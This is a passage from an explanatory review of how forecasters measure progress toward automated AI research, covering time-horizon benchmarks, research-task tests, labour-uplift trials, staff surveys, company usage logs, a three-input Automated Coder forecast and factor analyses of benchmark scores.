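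The doubling time has also been more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human timings, and no version changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. But if METR's timings were all wrong by as much as individual people's times typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

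These errors affect forecasts less than their size suggests. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it would shift a forecast by a little over four months. An error that grew with task length would be worse, because it would change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have caused such an error by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people, but couldn't test this without more data.

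### Tests closer to research

RE-Bench is closer to research than most of the tasks behind the time horizon, which are ordinary software work. In each of its seven problems, a person or an AI agent gets working code and the computing power to run experiments, and tries to improve a measurable result. One problem is to speed up a piece of graphics-chip code, and another is to use small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one. The score rises gradually as the solution improves, so METR could compare people and AI after different amounts of time.

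When METR first made this comparison, in 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents found the easy improvements quickly, but the experts made better use of extra time. Much of that advantage has since gone. Kinniment and colleagues found that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, the kind of work RE-Bench contains.

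PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether a model can replicate 20 published machine-learning papers. The model has to write the code itself, without seeing the original, and then run the experiments, whereas CORE-Bench only requires it to rerun a paper's existing code. PaperBench divides the work into 8,316 small requirements, such as implementing one step of a training method correctly, and a language model judges whether each has been met. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original tests, scored 21%, but it is several generations old, so its score is useful mainly as a starting point. On a subset of three papers, people with or working towards doctorates in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours.

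Some newer tests involve training a model. In PostTrainBench, an agent gets a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and has ten hours on one graphics chip to train it to do well on a particular test. The agent decides what data to use and how to train. In results published in early 2026, the best agent averaged 23%, compared with 51% for the versions trained by the base models' developers, who had far more time and computing power. Anthropic's task of speeding up training code is narrower but has no fixed maximum score. Claude Mythos Preview sped the code up about 52-fold.

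MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, is less related to research but involves much longer projects. A model has to rebuild a real program from scratch, and some of the programs contain tens of thousands of lines of code. Bogaart and colleagues reported in July 2026 that agents could work on this for weeks at a time and that the best model scored 56%. Software suits such long tests because a tester can run the copy and the original on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Few research projects that last for weeks have results that are so easy to check.

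Together, these tests cover writing research code, improving a method, reproducing a result and training a model, all on problems that someone else has already judged worth working on.

### The argument from closeness to the work

Todd says that if he could look at only one benchmark, he would choose METR's time horizon, because it focuses on the coding and AI research tasks most relevant to starting a feedback loop. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes the measure, quotes the AI Futures Project as calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

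Predicting AI research automation from the ECI requires assuming that progress on visual puzzles and mathematics goes along with progress on research code. A model trained only for machine-learning research would break this assumption, but its time horizon would probably be long. Predicting from a benchmark of research tasks requires a weaker assumption, that a model that can do some research tasks can do similar ones.

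The second reason is that human time is meaningful outside the test. A manager knows what it means to hand over a day's work. Cotra, who now works at METR, considers human time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. Forecasters can also ask how long the tasks in a research project take people and compare those times with the horizon.

But METR gets those hours by timing people who have never seen the project before, whom its staff compare to a new hire or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of real issues from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio applied generally, a task at the 27-hour horizon would take an experienced employee about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. Comparing the AI with a contractor is fair, since both start without knowing the project, but it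 doesn't show how the AI compares with the researchers whose work an AI company wants to automate.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the hours are badly misleading. He compared internal horizons from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates are extrapolations, so part of the gap could come from the conversion between the ECI and METR's scale. Still, a gap that large is a good reason not to read the horizon as the length of job a company can delegate.

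According to the feedback-loop argument, AI first starts to speed up its own development through coding. Companies can automate research engineering long before AI has good ideas, and faster engineering then helps them build the next model. On this view, a forecaster needs early warning of a change in coding ability, and an improvement in geography or creative writing is a distraction. Todd would watch Anthropic's AECI more closely than the ECI for the same reason. His best guess is that the AECI contains more coding and agent tasks and that the top of the ECI depends more on mathematics.

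This makes coding benchmarks a good guide to when the loop could start, but not to how strong it will be. Todd judged that time horizons of 14 hours at a 50% success rate and one hour at 80% should let AI do less than half of a researcher's work, which would make the researcher less than twice as productive. The productivity limit follows arithmetically from the share of work, but he based that share on his "sense" of how much the horizons would cover, and nobody has a tested formula for converting one into the other.

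### How long a horizon would be enough

The same gap affects forecasts of full automation. There is no agreed horizon at which a company could do without its human engineers, let alone its researchers. One might argue for a month, because many pieces of research take about that long, or for several years, because developing a research programme takes that long.

Exponential growth makes the disagreement less damaging than it sounds. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, and counting a working year as 2,000 hours, the waits would be:

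| Horizon needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | 3.6 months at first, each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 9 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| One working year | 22 months | 43 months | 17 months |
| Ten working years | 34 months | 67 months | 23 months |

At the current pace, a tenfold increase in the required horizon adds only a year to the forecast, and a 120-fold increase, from one working month to ten working years, adds about two. For the longer horizons, a forecaster's view of the pace matters as much as their view of the threshold.

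The final column assumes that the trend bends upwards, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would then grow without limit within 36 months, because the doubling times add up to 36 months. The 10% is invented, but many forecasters expect some bend of this kind. The usual reason, given by Todd, is that multi-week tasks require general skills in planning and correcting mistakes, and an AI that has learned those skills should be able to apply them to multi-month tasks. The curve would also have to bend upwards for AI ever to do everything people can do, however long it takes them, because such an AI would have no finite horizon.

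One of Todd's readers no longer accepts the argument about general skills. Junior programmers who become good at multi-week tasks, such as adding a major feature with little supervision, don't automatically become as good as senior programmers at planning and guiding a project with a million lines of code. Long projects seem to demand skills that shorter ones don't. This is a strong objection to the idea that longer tasks require almost no additional skill. It doesn't rule out an upward bend, because companies might train AI on those further skills just as quickly.

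Past data don't settle the question. METR compared different curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which would have shot up towards infinity. Epoch AI found faster growth from October 2024, but this was a single change from one steady pace to another rather than a pace that keeps increasing. If, as Fithian found, equal multiples of human time were unequal steps for AI among tasks of a few minutes, they may also be unequal among tasks of a few months, and nobody has enough tasks of that length to check.

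### Coding is one part of research

A horizon of any length on programming tasks would not establish whether AI can choose which experiments to run, or whether it can get better at a project by working on it, as researchers do. Epoch AI has a benchmark that tests something like the second ability by having models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. In July 2026 Bogaart and colleagues reported little evidence that models learned from their experience. Playing a board game is very different from doing research, but the result suggests that a model can be very good at programming and still lack an ability that research depends on.

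How serious this is depends on the milestone. An Automated Coder only has to replace software engineers, so a test of mostly software tasks covers much of what it has to do. The same test covers less of what a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do.

Supporters can reply that other abilities may be following the same path with a delay. METR has measured time horizons in several other domains and found similar exponential growth from different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. At the current pace, a skill whose horizon doubles as often as software's is about a year behind if its horizon is a tenth as long, and three years behind if it is a thousandth as long. If other skills do follow this pattern, software would be a leading indicator, and forecasters would need to add the right delay.

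Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether conditions change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at about the same pace on both. The reply works only for skills somebody has measured, however. METR can time a person fixing a bug and check whether the program then runs. To estimate a horizon for choosing a research direction, it would need many examples of people making such choices, each of which somebody could mark as right or wrong.

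## The case for measuring research work directly

Nobody has a large set of research decisions marked right or wrong, but AI companies make such decisions every week and record much of the work around them. A third group therefore wants to measure the work directly. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) warns against "streetlighting", which means extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure.

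With a direct measurement of labour uplift, forecasters would not have to infer it from test scores, though they would still have to estimate how much it speeds up progress. Labour uplift is difficult to measure reliably.

### Listing the work

Measuring how much of AI research is done by AI first requires a list of the tasks involved. Economists who study automation use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. The entry closest to a researcher at an AI company begins with analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", a task so broad that it covers almost everything such a researcher does.

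Epoch AI's alternative has more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running things, analysing results and communicating. "Running" alone includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips healthy and keeping the public product stable. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It then rated each task on how much current AI automates it:

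| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, without changing how people do the work |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

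With this list, a forecaster can see which parts of the job a benchmark covers, and repeated ratings would show automation spreading from task to task. But the ratings are outsiders' judgements, which Epoch AI calls quite subjective. A simple count of automated tasks would also treat all tasks as equal, although the last few left to humans could take most of their time. And because the list describes how humans do research, it includes tasks that AIs might not need to do, such as writing memos to summarise findings for colleagues.

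Chan and colleagues propose a broader set of 14 metrics, drawn from experiments, surveys, daily operations and company organisation. The set includes benchmark scores but doesn't rely on them alone. Several of the other metrics need only figures that a company already has. If AI is replacing researchers, computing should take a growing share of the research budget, more of the company's chips should go to running models for its own staff, and the number of researchers should eventually fall.

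Each of these figures can also change for other reasons. A company that buys chips for one large training run will spend a larger share of its budget on computing even if its researchers don't use AI agents. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. They also propose asking staff how AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, such as which research agenda to back, and listing the actions that AI systems may take without human approval. These two metrics cover some of the judgement that software benchmarks leave out.

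### Taking AI away from half the tasks

A controlled trial is the most direct way to measure what AI adds. In its early-2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) reports that AI slowed the developers by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had overestimated the time savings from AI by about 40 percentage points.

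METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. This time AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

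METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, and another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this problem worse. Timing was unreliable too, since people often worked on something else while their agents ran.

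METR could pay more, run shorter trials or assign the tasks itself. It could also randomise people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop participants from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer people would volunteer. The more useful AI becomes, the more it costs to persuade people to work without it, and a trial inside an AI company would mean taking the best tools away from highly paid staff. Trials worked well for testing whether AI helped at all, but they look much less practical for distinguishing a threefold uplift from a tenfold one.

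### Asking the staff

Surveys are cheap and can cover people whom no company would put through a trial, but their answers are hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, they could have meant at least two things. One is serial labour acceleration, where a fourfold figure means that AI is worth as much to the company as having everybody do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The other is the much weaker claim that last week's tasks, including any not worth doing by hand, would have taken four times as long without AI.

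The wording of survey questions greatly affects how much people say they gain from AI. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work, depending on the phrasing. Even these answers may be too high. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could find public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial.

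Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimated the serial labour acceleration from Mythos Preview at about 1.55 times, with low confidence. It thought well-informed Anthropic employees would also choose a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. If it came to believe the fourfold figure, it would shorten its median forecast for an Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3. Few other facts about AI companies would change a forecast that much, but Anthropic published almost nothing about how it ran the survey.

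Surveys can also err in the other direction. Anthropic had earlier asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the lowest available answer was a probability below 50%, so all 16 could have chosen it while thinking the chance was 40%. The form also told staff that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a risk level, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic then followed up only with the five people whose answers suggested a more capable model. METR objected that Anthropic had counted one of the five as a no, although that person never gave a direct answer.

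All of this would tend to make AI look less capable, whereas developers in the trial overstated how helpful it was. So no single adjustment would correct every survey.

Uplift also differs from replacement, since a model can evidently save people a lot of time without being able to take over from them. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported both the fourfold uplift and a new survey of 18 people about replacement. Only one of the 18 thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Staff listed weaknesses such as managing a vague task for a week and checking its own work.

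METR advises companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. Redwood Research would rather hear from employees who have thought hard about the definitions than from a representative sample. Both suggestions make sense for a question this confusing, although managers may have a motive to believe that an expensive tool is worth its price.

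### Reading the logs

Company records don't depend on people's impressions of their own productivity. The most detailed published set is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. Agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, a ratio that had passed one only in June. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025.

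These numbers mostly measure how much AI people use. An agent that spends eight hours on an approach that fails still adds a full agent-workday to the count. The rise in experiments is closer to a measure of research output, but OpenAI points out that its computing power also grew significantly, which would let people run more experiments anyway. Averages also don't show how widely use varies between researchers. The heaviest tenth of users spent more than $7,000 a day, and Fortune (2026) described the gap between typical researchers and the keenest adopters as more than tenfold. If the heaviest users are getting useful work from that spending, much of the possible uplift hasn't reached the median researcher yet.

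OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six categories. Output in every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text. Planning doesn't take many words, so its share of the text somewhat understates AI's part in it. Fewer researchers were posting in one of the main channels for technical help, and one team had stopped holding office hours. Changes like these are hard to quantify, but they suggest that agents are solving problems that used to take up colleagues' time.

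METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used similar records. A language model read 5,305 transcripts from seven staff members and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated times were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time people actually spent, depending on the person. METR treats this ratio as a soft upper bound on time savings because it covers only tasks that people chose to give to an agent.

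Kwa instead started from the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merged, which had risen eightfold. In his simplest model,

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. If that was half, and AI helped with nothing else, output rose by 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. The answer hardly changes with different assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work. Suppose it substitutes badly. Researchers would then move their time from coding to thinking, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster to produce eight times the code in the little time left for it. The extra thinking time still brings the uplift to 2.75. If code substitutes easily, the uplift is 2.9.

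The calculation is much more sensitive to the value of the code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote more lines for a given task when they could use AI, perhaps 1.8 times as many. If the same is true at Anthropic, correcting for the extra lines reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code the most, which lowers his uplift estimate to around 2. His central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with him. Estimates for Anthropic in spring 2026 range from Redwood Research's 1.55 to the staff's 4.

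### Why progress speeds up less than people do

Redwood Research's formula for converting labour uplift into faster AI research allows for the limited supply of computing power:

speed-up of AI research = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same and labour uplift is 4, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. But Redwood Research attributes only about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the other third to larger training runs, which don't automatically speed up when research does. The overall speed-up is then 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75.

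The exponent of 0.55 is a guess, and Redwood Research considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Putting all three through the same calculation gives:

| Labour uplift | Progress speed-up, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.2 |

Converting labour uplift into progress speed-up considerably shrinks the disagreement over Anthropic. With an exponent of 0.55, estimates of labour uplift from 1.55 to 4 become progress speed-ups from 1.2 to 1.8. The choice of exponent matters more as uplift grows.

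Redwood Research calculates that AI progress would double at a labour uplift of about 5.3. Kwa's figure of 3.5 uses the same exponent but is lower because it leaves out the third of progress that comes from larger training runs. Anthropic gave a far higher estimate in the Mythos Preview system card, where it said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be about 40. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where a 40-fold uplift more than doubles progress even with the lowest exponent. However, Redwood Research trusts its formula only for increases below about 30-fold, and Anthropic hasn't published its method. The difference matters because Anthropic treats a doubling caused by AI as a risk threshold, and a high estimate of the uplift required makes that threshold look distant.

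### A forecast from three numbers

Forecasters can also extrapolate labour uplift, as others do with time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) offered a model with only three inputs: current coding uplift, its growth rate, and the uplift at which an Automated Coder would exist. They did so partly because nobody knows how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that coding uplift was 2, that the amount by which it exceeded 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would exist at an uplift of 20.

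The model uses the excess over 1 because an uplift of 1 means AI adds nothing. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂(19)). At five months each, that is about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Coding uplift would reach 3 in January 2027, 5 that June and 9 that November.

The evidence for the three numbers is uneven. For today's uplift, Kokotajlo treated 1.04 from METR's second trial as roughly a lower bound and also considered Anthropic's survey figure of 4. The pace comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. At that rate the excess over 1 would double every two months, but Mythos Preview was unusually far above Anthropic's capability trend, and correcting for this gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened the doubling time to five months, partly out of deference to colleagues.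 The uplift of 20 was reduced slightly from the 32 produced by the group's larger model, and nobody has observed it.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Uplift is now 4 | September 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 10 months | March 2030 |
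| Automation needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The method's main attraction is that the threshold matters least. If survey bias leads staff to always report three times the true excess, the starting point is wrong but the measured doubling time is still correct. A bias that grew as staff became more enthusiastic about their tools would be worse, because it would look like faster growth.

The forecasters don't rely on this calculation alone. Assuming companies go as fast as technically feasible, their overall median forecasts for an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

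### Late, secret and hard to compare

Testers can run a benchmark as soon as a model exists, but they can measure uplift directly only after people have worked with the model for a while. Even so, uplift should rise well before full automation. On the three-number model's path, it would reach 5 about 11 months before the Automated Coder, which is useful warning if someone measures it promptly and publishes the result.

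Publication is the harder problem. The companies own the data and decide what to release and when. Even when METR wrote a critical review of Anthropic's survey, Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it didn't, and it removed nothing. Companies also have conflicting incentives, because reporting a large uplift helps to sell coding agents, while reporting a small one keeps a model below a risk threshold. OpenAI has said that the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards automated research. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting the more sensitive figures confidentially to governments, and possibly publishing only industry-wide totals.

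Detailed checking can correct some of the errors in self-reports. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. The company followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Surveys and usage logs would not have revealed this, but outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's result.

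Comparing companies is harder still because they publish different measures. Anthropic has published lines of code per engineer, while OpenAI has published agent-workdays and daily spending. OpenAI also counts people who manage projects or build infrastructure as "researchers". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model's ability to accelerate research inside the company as "in line with current trends", but outsiders can learn little from that unless they know how steep those trends are. OpenAI's use of Epoch AI's categories is a small step towards a common standard. Redwood Research wants a third party to ask employees, managers and leaders at every company the same questions, and METR hopes to repeat its survey inside the major ones.

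## Whether one general score already contains what the narrow tests show

Whether a forecaster needs a software benchmark as well as a general index depends on how strongly different skills are correlated across models. If models that do well on law and biology questions almost always do well at software too, the index already contains most of the information a software benchmark would provide. If the correlation is weak, the index could keep rising while the abilities that AI research needs don't improve, or barely rise while those abilities improve quickly.

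### How factor analysis works

Psychologists have argued over a similar question about people for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability contributed to performance on all of them. Factor analysis grew out of this idea.

Researchers begin with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and calculate how strongly each pair of columns is correlated. They then look for a small number of unseen quantities, called factors, that would produce those correlations. If there is only one factor, they assume that

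score on a benchmark = loading × factor + specific part

with every score rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The loading is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor. The specific part is everything the benchmark doesn't share with the others, including luck.

Suppose a coding test and a debugging test each have a loading of 0.8 on a general factor, and a law exam has a loading of 0.7. If that factor alone explains the correlations, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings, which is 0.64 for coding and debugging and 0.56 for either of them and the law exam. If coding and debugging instead correlate at 0.85, they must share something that the law exam lacks, and researchers would add a second factor for software. A general index would miss some of that shared software ability.

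A skill that only one benchmark tests can't form a factor, because factors come from correlations between benchmarks. It ends up in the part of the score specific to that benchmark, mixed with noise. A factor analysis therefore can't show whether research taste is a separate ability unless several benchmarks test it, and hardly any do.

Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep, and the number can depend heavily on the rule they use. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor that accounts for more variation than one average benchmark. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the corresponding factor in random data with the same number of models and benchmarks.

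### One factor, three or eight

The best-known early result for language models is a strong general factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on twelve tests and found that the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in typical studies of people. They did not call this factor artificial general intelligence, partly because their tests covered a narrower range than a full set of human intelligence tests.

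A general factor could also arise because some models are bigger than others. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this with 4,395 models and 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles, on tasks such as logical deduction and recognising sarcasm. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzles shared. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, and size accounted for 47% of the variation in models' scores on it (R² = 0.47). After Kearns removed the effect of size from every score, the average correlation between puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement between tests but leaves a good deal unexplained.

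Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. In the thesis's preferred statistical model, which includes size, two large factors replace the dominant one and account for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. But this statistical model also assumes that the relationship between ability and score is S-shaped rather than linear. When Kearns kept the S-shape and left size out, the two largest factors accounted for almost the same shares, 41% and 37%. The S-shaped curve therefore seems to have split the general factor, and adding size made little difference.

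In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one. They interpreted these as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. Together they explained 82% of the variation in scores. The sample was small, and the statistical model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on a fit index for which researchers usually want at least 0.90. The three factors were also positively correlated, so they don't rule out a general ability.

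Burnell and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). This doesn't prove that the tuning caused either difference, but it does suggest that a change in training could improve one ability at the expense of another. A single score would then show only the net effect.

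Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They chose the number using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors together explain 85% of the variation. They also assumed the factors were uncorrelated, which spreads any general ability across all eight instead of showing it as one large factor. The eight factors are therefore compatible with a strong general ability.

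The eight factors still separate models that look alike on a single scale. Maimon and colleagues compared two models with nearly equal ratings (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that the models had quite different strengths. The tasks also overlapped enough that the researchers could reconstruct a model's scores on all 44 fairly accurately from its results on just 12.

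Differences between models that a general factor doesn't explain can matter for AI research, because they may reflect how well the models work as agents. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the largest component of the data behind the ECI captured about half the variation. A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it did well at operating computers and completing office tasks, but badly at video questions and the hardest mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, and GPT-5 was the lowest.

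Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence that companies have to work on different abilities separately. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Some evidence also suggests that the general factor has weakened, but it comes from very few models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared successive periods using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The largest component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. With only four models, the largest component would typically explain around 60% of the variation even if the four benchmarks were unrelated. The later figure therefore can't show whether a general factor remained, let alone how much it had weakened.

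### What release dates do to correlations

Newer models are better at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will agree if they cover models from enough different years. Suppose two skills have nothing in common except that companies improve both by 14 points a year. Around that trend, each model's two scores vary independently, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If releases are spread evenly over time, the correlation between the skills depends on how long a period the data cover:

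| Period covered | Correlation between the two skills |
|---|---|
| Five years | 0.98 |
| One year | 0.64 |
| Three months | 0.10 |
| One month | 0.01 |

Knowing which of two models released in the same month was better at one skill would be almost no help in guessing which was better at the other, even though either skill would look like an excellent guide to the other across five years of data.

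Epoch AI warns that the correlations it finds between benchmarks may partly reflect the general improvement of models over time. Its time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, a benchmark of long stories, includes only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those on other tests. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The gap may be small because one index captures most of what the narrow tests measure, but a shared trend over time would also make it small.

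On real benchmarks, a model's general score carries information about its performance on an unseen benchmark that its age doesn't. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* with 38 models and six benchmarks. They hid one benchmark, calculated a general score from the other five, and used older models to estimate how that score related to the hidden benchmark. Their predictions for newer models had a typical error of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 14.6 points when they used only release dates.

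That advantage shrinks in a true forecast, because the future model's general score is unknown. Pimpale and colleagues had to predict the general score from the date, then the benchmark score from the general score. For the best models of each period, the typical error was 8.2 points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted the benchmark score directly from the date. An index can help even when the forecaster cares about only one test, probably because its trend is smoother.

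Skills that rose together across past models may also stop doing so, for example if a company shifts most of its effort to research agents. The past correlation would not reveal this in advance, because the skills would have risen together in all the data from before the shift.

### Two tests on models from 2026

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, checked both the number of factors and how well they predict, using newer models than the earlier studies. Zhu used a copy of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from 6 July 2026, with 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so the same model can appear more than once. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

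Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work. GDPval contains professional tasks. In Terminal-Bench v2.1, agents complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, and in two benchmarks from the τ-Bench family, they use tools while dealing with a simulated customer. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, physics, long documents and following instructions, among other things. Zhu set the hypotheses and pass marks before looking at the data.

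Zhu first asked whether the four work-related benchmarks form a factor of their own. In an analysis with three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. About half the variation between models on this factor was associated with their release date (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the time trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the largest factor's share fell to 59.6%. This fall of 14.9 percentage points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7.

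Parallel analysis supported only one factor, before and after the correction for dates. Under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance, this meant that the work-related benchmarks did not measure a separate ability. They grouped together when Zhu kept three factors anyway, but those factors were strongly correlated. With 96 configurations, the test would detect a second factor only if it were fairly large.

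The percentages depend on technical choices. When Zhu applied an S-shaped transformation to the scores, the largest factor's share rose from 74.5% to 91.8%. A similar transformation had split up the general factor in Kearns's data. A forecaster therefore has little reason to care whether a study puts the general factor at 60% or 90%.

For Zhu's other test, which is closer to what a forecaster needs, Zhu hid one benchmark and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. For the four work-related benchmarks, R² was 0.771 with the average and 0.808 with the factors. The factors reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), roughly a sixth of the error left by the average. On this scale, guessing the same average score for every model gives an error of about 1.

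On Terminal-Bench v2.1, the benchmark most like software work, the gain was 0.028, and its interval (0.001 to 0.056) barely excluded zero. The factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average. The extra information is therefore spread across the whole set rather than specific to paid work.

This modest gain depends on the prediction method. It appeared with two linear methods, which add up the factors with fixed weights. With two tree-based methods, which sort models through a series of yes-or-no questions, the factors did worse than the plain average, by 0.23 and 0.18. The tree-based methods were less accurate overall, which is a reason to trust them less, but Zhu had not specified in the plan which method would count.

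The test is also easier than predicting a new kind of work. When Zhu hid Terminal-Bench v2.1, the other eleven benchmarks still included Terminal-Bench Hard, which contains similar tasks, and the other three work-related tests. Zhu did not hide all four work-related tests at once. A high R² therefore shows that a broad set of benchmarks can predict one more test of a familiar kind. Someone predicting how well AI chooses research directions has no such set of related tests.

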